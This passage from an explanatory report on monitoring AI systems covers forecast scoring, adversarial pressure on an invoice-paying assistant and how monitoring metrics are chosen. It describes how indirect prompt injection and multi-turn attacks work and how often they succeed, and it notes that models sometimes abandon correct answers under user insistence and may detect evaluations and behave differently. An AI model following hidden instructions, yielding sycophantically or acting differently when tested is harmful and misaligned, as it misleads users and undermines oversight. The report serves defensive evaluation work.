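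Revisions to a forecast allow another test. A system that uses all the available information should be about as likely to revise too far as not far enough. If a system's forecasts keep moving in the same direction for weeks after a single announcement, it is reacting too slowly.

### Rare events

An average Brier score gives little information about how well a system forecasts rare events. Suppose a system gives a 1% probability to events that happen 5% of the time. Its forecasts are too low by a factor of five, but its expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse than if it had given 5%. Among 20 such independent events, there is a 36% chance that none occurs, in which case the system that gave 1% would score better than one that gave 5%. By the formula above, detecting the difference reliably takes about 930 questions.

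The log score puts more weight on such errors, but it can't make up for a lack of events. Checking the calibration of a system that forecasts rare disasters may require combining many kinds of event, which assumes that the system makes similar errors on all of them.

Easy questions can also hide differences on the uncertain ones. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If two systems score the same on those and differ by 0.02 on the rest, their overall scores differ by only 0.01. It makes sense to report the two groups separately, split by the market price at the time of the forecast, because splitting by outcome would reward systems that happened to guess boldly.

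### Forecasts that influence what they predict

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If customers read that a supplier is likely to fail, they may take their business elsewhere and cause the failure. A warning about a shortage can prevent the shortage if it leads buyers to stock up early enough.

Calibration can't reveal whether a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a supplier has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability $p$ raises the chance to $0.2 + 0.5p$. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the chance to 30%. A forecast of 40% would be right, since $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. Over many similar suppliers, a system that forecast 40% each time would be perfectly calibrated while doubling the number of failures.

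A forecast that prevents what it predicts can look wrong, as a triage alert can when early treatment works. As with alerts, the operator could withhold a random half of the forecasts from users and compare how often the predicted events occur in each half. This works for forecasts sent to individual clients, but not for a single public forecast about a central bank, which can't be shown to some people and withheld from others.

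Market prices become a less independent baseline for judging an AI forecasting system when traders act on its forecasts. Their trades move the price towards the forecasts, so the system's measured skill against the market could shrink even if its forecasts are as accurate as before. This may already be happening. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says AI forecasts are probably having a small effect on financial markets because some customers use them in trading, though this is the company's own impression rather than a measurement. Recording the price just before each forecast is released reduces the problem, but the price may still reflect the system's earlier forecasts.

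## Which signals are informative when decision support reads untrusted inputs?

*Adversarial pressure* means deliberate attempts, through inputs or conversation, to make a system behave wrongly. The invoice assistant is exposed to it because some of the people who write the documents it reads profit from its mistakes, whereas a central bank doesn't set interest rates to make a forecasting system wrong.

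Drift can hurt a system by chance, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which the system does worst and tries something else when an attempt fails. Averages can therefore look normal during a successful attack. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 documents a month, ten of them are hostile, and all ten succeed. Accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. If all ten land in a bin that normally holds 5% of the documents, the population stability index is about 0.00002, far below the 0.2 at which financial firms typically react.

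### Three ways to mislead an assistant

The invoice assistant faces three kinds of pressure:

- *Altered data*: a document contains false facts, such as a changed amount or bank account number.
- *Hidden instructions*: text in a document tells the assistant to do something that its user never asked for. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.
- *Insistence*: a user keeps rejecting a correct answer in the hope that the assistant will give in.

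An assistant can read an altered invoice accurately and still recommend the wrong payment. To catch this, the operator has to compare the invoice with something the sender can't edit, such as the account number already on file.

Hidden instructions can succeed because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). A test for hidden instructions checks whether the assistant did something outside the user's request. A test for insistence compares the assistant's answers before and after the user objects.

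### Four rates that belong together

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Operators also need to know how often the system does its job correctly, both under attack and without one, and how often it raises a false alarm on harmless inputs. The table gives invented figures for three versions of the invoice assistant.

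| Version | Attack success rate | Correct under attack | Correct without attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B: has no defences | 40% | 55% | 95% | 0% |
| C: stops when suspicious | 1% | 55% | 80% | 15% |

Version A has a perfect score on attack success rate but is useless. Version B looks best in tests that use only harmless invoices. B and C do equally well under attack, but when they fail, C mostly stops and asks for help, while B mostly does what the attacker wanted.

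Real models show the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the testing report released with the model, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious coding requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%. On requests that were harmless or had legitimate uses, Sonnet 5 succeeded 91.6% of the time and Opus 5 succeeded 99.8% of the time. A buyer who compared only refusals of malicious requests would pick Sonnet 5, even though it failed legitimate users far more often.

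A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that a weak model may accept the attacker's instruction but fail to carry it out. An upgrade that only made such a system more capable could therefore make it more dangerous.

### How AgentDojo measured it

AgentDojo was an early benchmark for *agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as email or online banking. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, a messaging service, travel booking and banking) and 27 goals for an attacker. Each case pairs a task with an attacker's goal from the same setting, which gives

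$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629 \text{ cases}.$$

The last product, the banking set, is the closest to the invoice assistant. In one task the agent has to pay a bill from a file, and one attacker wants it to send money to a different account.

After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They reported three of the four rates above. They counted a case under attack as correct only if the agent completed the task with no harmful side effects. They also sometimes counted a case as broken if any of several attacks worked, which better represents an attacker who can choose among attacks.

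In the first tests, every model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. Attacks against the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a second model screened for attacks. Most models' task performance fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026) used it to measure both attack success and task completion for agents with a guard model that checks each action. It also used AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful. Such cases are important for invoices, because a defence that ignored every instruction in a document would also ignore a supplier's request to quote a reference number.

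### No successes in 300 tests

Suppose testers run $n$ independent attacks and none succeeds. The highest success rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 1%. An attacker who makes $k$ independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

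| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The testers would need about 5,800 tests without a successful attack to show, with the same confidence, that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rightly describes a 1% success rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

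### When attempts are not independent

Attacks on the same weakness tend to succeed or fail together, and this changes the arithmetic in more than one direction.

Take two systems, each tested on 100 scenarios. The first gives way to 1% of attempts in every scenario. The second gives way every time in one scenario and never in the other 99. Both have an attack success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker will have broken about 63 scenarios on the first system and one on the second. In general, if the success rate $p$ varies between scenarios,

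$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^k,$$

so the formula for independent attempts overstates an attacker's chance against a randomly chosen scenario. But attackers don't have to choose at random. On the second system, anyone who finds the weak scenario gets in at the first attempt, every time. The second system is also easier to repair.

Published results look more like the second system than the first. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The Opus 5 card reports a more extreme case from tests where the model operated a graphical interface. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every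 scenario had that same success rate, attacks would have succeeded in about nine of them.

If an attacker learns from failures, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so a formula based on the first attempt will understate the danger.

Repetition also weakens the evidence from a test in which no attack succeeds. If 300 tests consist of ten attacks with 30 trivial variations each, and the variations of each attack succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as ten tests. The true success rate for new attacks could then be as high as 26%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) warns that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. AgentDojo's 629 cases likewise come from only 97 tasks and 27 goals, so an error margin that treats the cases as independent will be too narrow.

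Victims aren't independent either. Anthropic notes that one hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing targets. A supplier of invoice software with 1,000 customers should therefore consider that a rare successful attack could hit all of them in the same week.

### Attack figures from 2026

An attack success rate depends on the attacker, the number of attempts, the setting and the defences, so a rate reported without these details is hard to use.

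*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Each participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without showing any sign of it in its final reply to the user. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

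The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the results can't show how many attacks a company will face, and they don't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

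Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also maintains a benchmark of attacks collected this way. Anthropic and OpenAI report results on it. The table shows these results alongside Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 with reasoning mode on. The last column gives the chance that at least one attempt in a scenario succeeds.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Success |
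|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | Off | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | On | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | Off | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | On | 1 of 14 scenarios |
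| Web browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | Off | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Web browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | On | 0 of 129 scenarios |

The first two rows use different attack sets, which alone can change a score substantially, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. For example, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on the smaller set. On the larger set, they succeeded 27.0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

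Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the average success rates of hidden instructions in OpenAI's own tests of three versions of GPT-5.6: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna did best on those tests but worst on Gray Swan's smaller set, where the rates were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI's figures are averages per attempt and Gray Swan's are the chance of success over 15 attempts, which could explain part of the reversal. Still, a customer who had seen only one set of results would not have known that the other ranked the models differently.

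The attacker's skill also has a large effect on how often attacks succeed. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while people attacking the same model succeeded in only a small share of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

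Defences that stop a fixed set of known attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Developers also learn little from a fixed test once their models nearly always pass, so a perfect score on an old test may be weak evidence about the model. Anthropic has retired a benchmark on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for the same reason.

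A result from one setting doesn't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A supplier's coding figures are therefore nearly irrelevant to the invoice assistant.

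No attack on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model, which makes the result stronger than a pass on a fixed list of attacks. But it is still compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.3% of scenarios of that kind. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower that bound to 0.23%, but the clustering in Anthropic's other tests suggests they are not independent.

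### When the user insists

Pressure on the assistant can come from its user as well as from instructions hidden in documents. A manager who wants an invoice paid may keep telling the assistant that its warning is wrong. Rao and colleagues list sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the problems reported after release.

An operator can use test invoices to measure how often an objection alone changes the assistant's answer. The tester asks for advice, objects to the answer without offering new evidence, and records whether the answer changes. Suppose the assistant is right about 160 of 200 invoices at first. After the objection, it abandons 32 of its right answers (20%) and corrects 20 of its 40 wrong ones (50%), so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The operator should report both percentages, because an assistant that never changed its answer would abandon no right answers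 but would be impossible to correct. A second round, in which the tester offers good evidence such as a signed delivery note, checks whether the assistant changes its answer when it should.

The test invoices should cover many kinds of advice because some answers are probably easier to change than others, as the less stable beliefs were in Dies and colleagues' study.

Persistence also matters when the user wants something forbidden. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker responded to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the sample sizes, 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations, and these success rates:

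| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single prompts would have poorly predicted how these models behave in conversation. Nova Micro looks much worse than Gemini 3 Pro in the first column and much better in the second. Its rate also fell in conversation, even though a conversation gives the attacker more chances, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its conversation rate to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation showing this kind of difference between settings.

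Cisco measured whether models would abandon a refusal, which is a different failure from abandoning a correct answer. A model could keep refusing forbidden requests and still agree that a forged invoice was genuine. The results still support testing whole conversations and counting a conversation as a failure if the assistant gives in at any point. OpenAI scores its multi-turn tests similarly, passing a model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

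### Confidence under attack

Operators have weak grounds for expecting an assistant to be unsure about hostile documents and pass them to a person. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agents can't tell the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail, even in tests with no attacker.

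An attacker makes high confidence even less reliable, because the forgeries that pass a confidence cutoff are the ones that fooled the assistant. Suppose the company automatically pays any invoice that the assistant is at least 95% confident it should pay. In a typical month, 1,000 invoices from honest suppliers pass this cutoff, and the assistant is right about 970 of them. The other 30 are duplicates or contain innocent mistakes, such as a wrong amount. Someone then sends 100 forgeries. The cutoff stops 95 of them, but the assistant is wrong about all five that pass, despite being at least 95% confident in each.

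This barely changes calibration over the whole month. Accuracy above the cutoff falls from 97.0% to 96.5% (970/1,005). The attacker has also learned which kind of forgery gets through and can send more of it next month. To find out whether confidence is still informative, the operator has to measure calibration separately on attacked cases, using testers who know there is a cutoff and try to get past it.

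### Paying suppliers

When the invoice assistant recommends payments, some of the useful signals come from planted tests and others from live traffic:

| Signal | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success within a set number of attempts | Planted attacks | Covers only attacks the testers tried |
| Correct recommendations, with and without attacks | Test invoices | Test invoices may be easier than real ones |
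| Right answers abandoned under insistence | Test conversations | Staff may argue better than testers |
| False alarms | Harmless test documents, checked live alerts | Checking takes staff time |
| Recommended payments to new or changed accounts | Live traffic | Most changes are legitimate |
| Recommendations that staff overrule | Live traffic | A forgery can fool staff as well |
| Suppliers who report a missing payment | Live traffic | Arrives weeks late |

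The operator can't compute an attack success rate from live traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. The number of blocked attacks is hard to interpret, because it rises both when more people attack and when the detector improves, and it falls when attackers learn to avoid detection.

Base rates cause the same problem here as in triage. If ten of 10,000 documents are hostile, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alerts, of which nine or ten are real. Staff will soon learn that most alerts are false. It helps to interrupt them only for documents that would lead to a payment.

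The assistant's written reply is a poor signal of an attack. In the competition, most successful attacks left a reply that appeared normal to the user. The operator should log what the assistant did, such as which files it opened and which account it proposed to pay, and have a program compare each recommendation with the purchase order and the account on file. This check also catches altered data, where the assistant relies on a false number without following any malicious instruction.

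Planted tests and live monitoring can overlap. The operator can send a fake invoice through the normal channel and stop any payment at the last step, which tests the staff and the software together. The fake should look like ordinary mail. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

### Severity before counts

Suppose that 10 in 1,000 attacks succeed against version D of the assistant, and each one puts an invoice in the wrong spending category, which costs £50 to fix. Only one in 1,000 succeeds against version E, and it sends £80,000 to a thief. D's attack success rate is ten times E's, but E loses 160 times as much money per 1,000 attacks, £80,000 compared with £500.

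For attacks that aim at different actions, the expected loss is

$$L = \sum_i n_i\,a_i\,c_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of attempts aimed at action $i$, $a_i$ their success rate and $c_i$ the cost when one succeeds. A test set fixes the $n_i$ in advance, but real attackers don't. They will move towards whichever action pays best for them, so an average over the test set's mix can look reassuring while the expensive action remains exposed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend measuring the frequency and the severity of violations separately.

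OpenAI's card for Astra reports bad outcomes by type in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tests measured mistakes rather than responses to hidden instructions, but operators need this kind of breakdown. GPT-5.6 Sol produced any bad outcome in 18.8% of cases. The rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions, which should matter most to a company that uses the assistant for payments, and 2.9% for destructive actions.

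The card also reports that telling the model when to ask for the user's approval cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Someone who tracked only Astra's overall rate might have concluded that the approval step wasn't worth adding.

Some of the best protections don't change the attack success rate. If the company caps unreviewed payments at £1,000, an attacker can fool the assistant just as often but steal far less each time. Requiring a person to approve each payment also limits the damage, provided the reviewer can see something the attacker didn't write. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary of a forged invoice will usually approve it, but one who sees the proposed account number next to the number on file has a good chance of noticing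 that they differ.

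## How are metrics chosen for a particular use?

Monitoring software can compute far more metrics than anyone can act on. In the survey *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), 77% of participants said they monitored their live systems, and they relied heavily on statistical metrics and thresholds. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) finds that practitioners still report false and badly prioritised alerts because the metrics and thresholds don't suit the use. It also finds little published guidance on choosing better ones.

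### From a decision to a short list

An operator can work towards a short list in five steps:

1. Name the decision that the system affects.
2. List the ways the system can fail, with the cost of each.
3. For each failure, write down what would be visible, how soon and to whom.
4. Ask who can influence the inputs.
5. Keep only the metrics whose result would change what someone does.

For the triage score, the decision is which patients a nurse sees first. Part of the list might look like this:

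| Failure | Cost | What is visible | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score misses a patient with sepsis | Late treatment, possibly death | A diagnosis with no earlier alert | Days, if someone orders the tests | Ward doctors |
| The score raises too many false alerts | Nurses' time, slower response to real alerts | Alerts per shift, minutes from alert to examination | Same day | Ward manager |
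| Laboratory results stop reaching the software | Many missed cases at once | Share of patients with missing results | Minutes | IT staff |
| The score misses more cases in one group | Late treatment for that group | Missed cases by group | Months or years | Nobody, unless the hospital counts them |

The last row shows why the list should include who would notice a problem. No single doctor sees enough patients to spot a gap between groups, so the hospital has to assign someone to look for it.

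Weighing the harms of different errors against each other is controversial. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss multiplying the penalty for one type of error by a factor that expresses its relative importance. They point out that using any such factor means accepting that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject on ethical grounds. A hospital can avoid stating a factor by setting separate limits on missed cases and false alerts, but the two limits still imply a trade-off, because the hospital has to decide which one to relax if both are hard to meet.

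The fourth step covers more than attackers. Doctors influenced the first version of Epic's sepsis score without meaning to, through their antibiotic orders.

For the fifth step, the hospital can write down how it will respond before it sees any results. For example, if more than 5% of laboratory results are missing for an hour, nurses go back to checking every patient by hand. If nobody can write a response like this for a metric, the metric doesn't belong on the dashboard, though the hospital may still want to keep the data for later investigations.

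### How informative is an alarm?

Suppose the invoice assistant gives markedly worse advice in 1% of weeks. A monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, it raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how informative an alarm is, separately from how common the failure is:

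$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no failure})} = \frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16.$$

Multiplying the odds of failure before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of 16/115, or 13.9%. If 10% of weeks were bad, the same alarm would mean a 64% chance of failure. A week without an alarm has a ratio of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, which lowers the probability of failure from 1% to 0.2%.

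A monitor's likelihood ratio depends on which failure it is meant to detect. When the ratio is 1, alarms are equally common with and without the failure, so they don't help detect it. A monitor that checks only inputs has a ratio of 1 for concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but it may have a very high ratio for a broken data feed.

Reducing false alarms often helps more than catching more failures. In the example, there is a 14% chance that a week is bad when the alarm goes off. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% raises that chance to 24%, while catching every bad week raises it only to 17%.

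Whether 14% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Suppose an investigation costs £2,000 and catching a bad week early saves £20,000. An investigation is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 10%, so the operator should investigate after an alarm and not otherwise. The average weekly gain is

$$0.008 \times £20{,}000 - 0.0575 \times £2{,}000 = £160 - £115 = £45,$$

where 0.008 is the share of weeks with a correct alarm and 0.0575 the share with any alarm. If the monitor costs more than £45 a week to run, the operator is better off without it. If an investigation cost £5,000, the required probability would be 25% and the operator would do nothing after an alarm. The same monitor, with the same likelihood ratio, would then fail the fifth step.

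### Testing a signal before relying on it

An operator can estimate a monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate by *replay*, which means running the monitor over old logs with only the data that would have been available on each date. The detection rate comes from weeks with a known failure, and the false alarm rate comes from healthy weeks.

Most operators have few failures to replay. If the monitor catches four of five past failures and raises an alarm in 5 of 100 healthy weeks, the 95% confidence intervals are 28% to 99% for detection and 1.6% to 11.3% for false alarms. Combining opposite ends of these intervals, we find that the likelihood ratio could be as low as 2.5 or as high as 60. At a base rate of 1%, the chance of failure after an alarm would then be anywhere from 2.5% to 38%.

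Replay also tends to make a monitor look better than it is. The known failures in the logs are only those that somebody noticed, and these are probably easier to detect than the rest. An operator who adjusts the alarm threshold until the monitor catches those five failures will overestimate how many new ones it would catch, so the operator should set some of the five aside for the final test.

*Fault injection* provides more cases for testing a monitor. The operator copies fault-free data and introduces a known fault, such as recording temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, deleting a laboratory result, switching to a smaller model or adding forged invoices. Repeating this with faults of different sizes shows the smallest fault the monitor reliably detects. The test should also include harmless changes, such as renumbered wards, because a monitor that reacts to those will waste staff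 time.

The comparison must be one that the operator can also make in live use, unlike the one with clean copies in Solozobov's noise experiment.

Each test should record the *warning time*, which is the time between the alarm and when staff would have noticed the problem without it. Suppose a laboratory feed breaks at 8:00, the monitor raises an alarm at 10:00, and nurses would have noticed at 18:00. The warning time is eight hours. If organising manual checks takes three hours, the monitor gives the hospital five hours of protection. If the warning time were less than three hours, the monitor would give no protection, however reliable its alarms were.

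Flanagan, Das and colleagues, mainly staff at the American bank BNY, make a similar case for banks in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025). Past data covers only conditions that have already occurred, so they recommend using synthetic data to simulate severe but plausible events, such as a market crash, before release. They also recommend attacking the metrics themselves, because a small change to an input can sometimes cause a large change in a metric. Synthetic tests are limited because someone has to think of each fault, and invented faults are often cleaner than real ones.

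An operator with no past failures can still work out how good a monitor would need to be. Running the monitor silently for a few months gives the false alarm rate. If 100 weeks have passed without a failure, the rule from the previous section puts the failure rate at no more than about 3% of weeks, provided someone would have noticed a failure. If failures occur in 1% of weeks and false alarms in 5%, and an alarm must mean at least a 10% probability of failure, the likelihood ratio must be at least 11, so the monitor must catch at least 55% of failures. Fault injection, or failures reported by other organisations that use the same system, can help the operator judge whether 55% is realistic.

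### Does the metric measure what it is named for?

A monitor can pass these tests and still track the wrong thing. A metric is *valid* if it measures what its name implies and its users claim it measures. The cost score that American health systems used to select patients predicted costs well in both racial groups, but it was not a valid measure of medical need.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. The figure may be correct, but people are likely to think it measures how well the app finds cancer. Accuracy doesn't show that for a disease as rare as melanoma.

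An operator might measure the invoice assistant's error rate by counting how often staff overrule its recommendations. That number will fall if the assistant improves, but also if staff get busier and stop checking. To find out why it fell, the operator can have an expert review a random sample of the recommendations that staff accepted. A valid error rate should go up when someone deliberately adds mistakes to the recommendations and stay the same when only the workload changes.

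Expert ratings have validity problems too. Flanagan and colleagues warn that experts may knowingly or unknowingly give generous scores to speed up a model's approval. New guidelines can change what reviewers count as factual, so a score can change even if the system doesn't. Flanagan and colleagues suggest hiding from reviewers which model they are rating, rotating reviewers and tracking how often reviewers agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because reviewers who are all in a hurry may agree on scores that are too high.

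The choice of what to count also affects validity. A dataset of skin images may contain several from the same patient. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the result partly measures how well the model recognises patients from the training data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that splitting the data by patient gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the properties of individual images across the two sets.

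### Compared with what?

Most metrics mean little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which changes the operator can see. Suppose the triage score's sensitivity starts at 62% and falls by half a point a month. Each month will look reassuringly close to the one before, but after a year sensitivity will be six points below its level at release. A fixed baseline from July would show that decline, but it would also raise alarms every winter, when more patients arrive with infections. A hospital can compare results with the same month of the previous year to allow for the season, and with the period just after release to detect slow decline.

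The baseline period also needs checking. If the laboratory feed was already faulty when the hospital recorded its reference data, the monitor will treat the fault as normal and may raise an alarm when someone repairs it.

The relevant baseline for deciding whether to keep a system is what people would use without it. This could be doctors' own judgement for triage, a market price for forecasting, or a simple check of account numbers for invoices.

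### The pull of whatever is easy to measure

Drift statistics are cheap and available from the first day, while counting missed cases of sepsis costs money and takes months. Without a deliberate effort, a dashboard will mostly show drift, even though missed cases are the more serious failure.

This becomes worse when people start working towards the number. Zhou, Finley and colleagues (2022), in *Towards User-Centered Metrics for Trustworthy AI in Immersive Cyberspace*, warn that a model optimised mainly for the chosen metrics may do well on them but fall short of its original goals. Flanagan and colleagues mention lawsuits against two American health insurers over the use of AI to deny claims, which allege that human review sometimes took as little as 1.2 seconds per claim. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the insurers may have optimised for speed or cost without considering whether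 decisions were clinically appropriate. The allegations don't establish what the insurers measured.

A simple safeguard is to finish the list of failures before looking at which metrics the software can compute, and to leave a blank next to any failure that has no metric. With a blank next to "misses a patient with sepsis", people are less likely to assume that a full dashboard means good monitoring.

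### What each signal can show in each use

The table applies these considerations to the five kinds of signal.

| Signal | Triage score | Forecasting system | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional drift | Shows new equipment or a different mix of patients. Useless if the disease changes but the readings don't. | Shows that users are asking about new subjects. Useless for finding out whether forecasts on familiar subjects have got worse. | Shows new suppliers or document formats, and repeated test prompts can reveal a changed model. Useless against a few forgeries among thousands of invoices. |
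| Calibration | Shows whether a score of 10% means a 10% risk. Useless if the hospital learns outcomes only for patients with alerts. | Shows whether events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Useless until enough questions resolve, especially for rare events. | Shows whether 95% confidence justifies automatic payment. Useless against fraud if the operator checks only honest invoices. |
| Confidence coherence | Shows whether a language model that reads notes reacts to wording. Useless for a fixed formula that gives one number per patient. | Shows contradictory forecasts on the first day. Useless as evidence of accuracy if developers trained the system on the same checks. | Shows advice that depends on how staff phrase the question. Useless against a forgery that fools the assistant under every phrasing. |
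| Fairness measures | Show whose cases the score misses. Useless if doctors rarely test one of the groups. | Show whether forecasts about people or firms are worse for some groups. Useless for questions such as interest rates, which have no groups to compare. | Show whether a supplier's name or country changes the advice. Useless for suppliers too rare to compare, unless the operator creates test invoices. |
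| Behaviour under adversarial pressure | Shows whether staff could raise a score by entering false readings. Useless if all inputs come directly from trusted equipment. | Shows whether planted articles can move a forecast. Useless if the system reads only trusted data. | Shows how often forgeries and hidden instructions succeed. Useless for attacks that nobody has tried. |

Each cell describes a typical case, and its entry can change if the system changes. For example, if the hospital let patients enter their own symptoms from home, adversarial pressure would matter much more for triage because some people would exaggerate to be seen sooner.

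### Published selection schemes

Zhou and colleagues propose seven questions for choosing metrics of trustworthiness. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Which requirements of trustworthiness need assessing?
2. Who cares most about the issue: administrators, users, regulators or society?
3. What is each party's main concern?
4. Who is the likely adversary?
5. What data are available for computing the metrics?
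6. How difficult and costly is the assessment?
7. Will the metrics stay valid over time?

The list overlaps with the five steps above, but it begins with requirements such as fairness, privacy and robustness instead of a decision and its failures. None of its questions covers whether a result would change anyone's action, so a valid, affordable metric that nobody uses could pass. It does add useful questions about cost and validity over time. The paper grew out of a survey of search engines, recommendation systems and computer networks, and it doesn't test whether people who use the questions choose better metrics. Zhou and colleagues recommend regular user studies as a check on the metrics an operator selects.

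*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score how thoroughly a system has been examined, from level 1 to level 4, on five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each score applies to one task, so the same language model could score differently for summarising reports and for answering questions about nuclear science.

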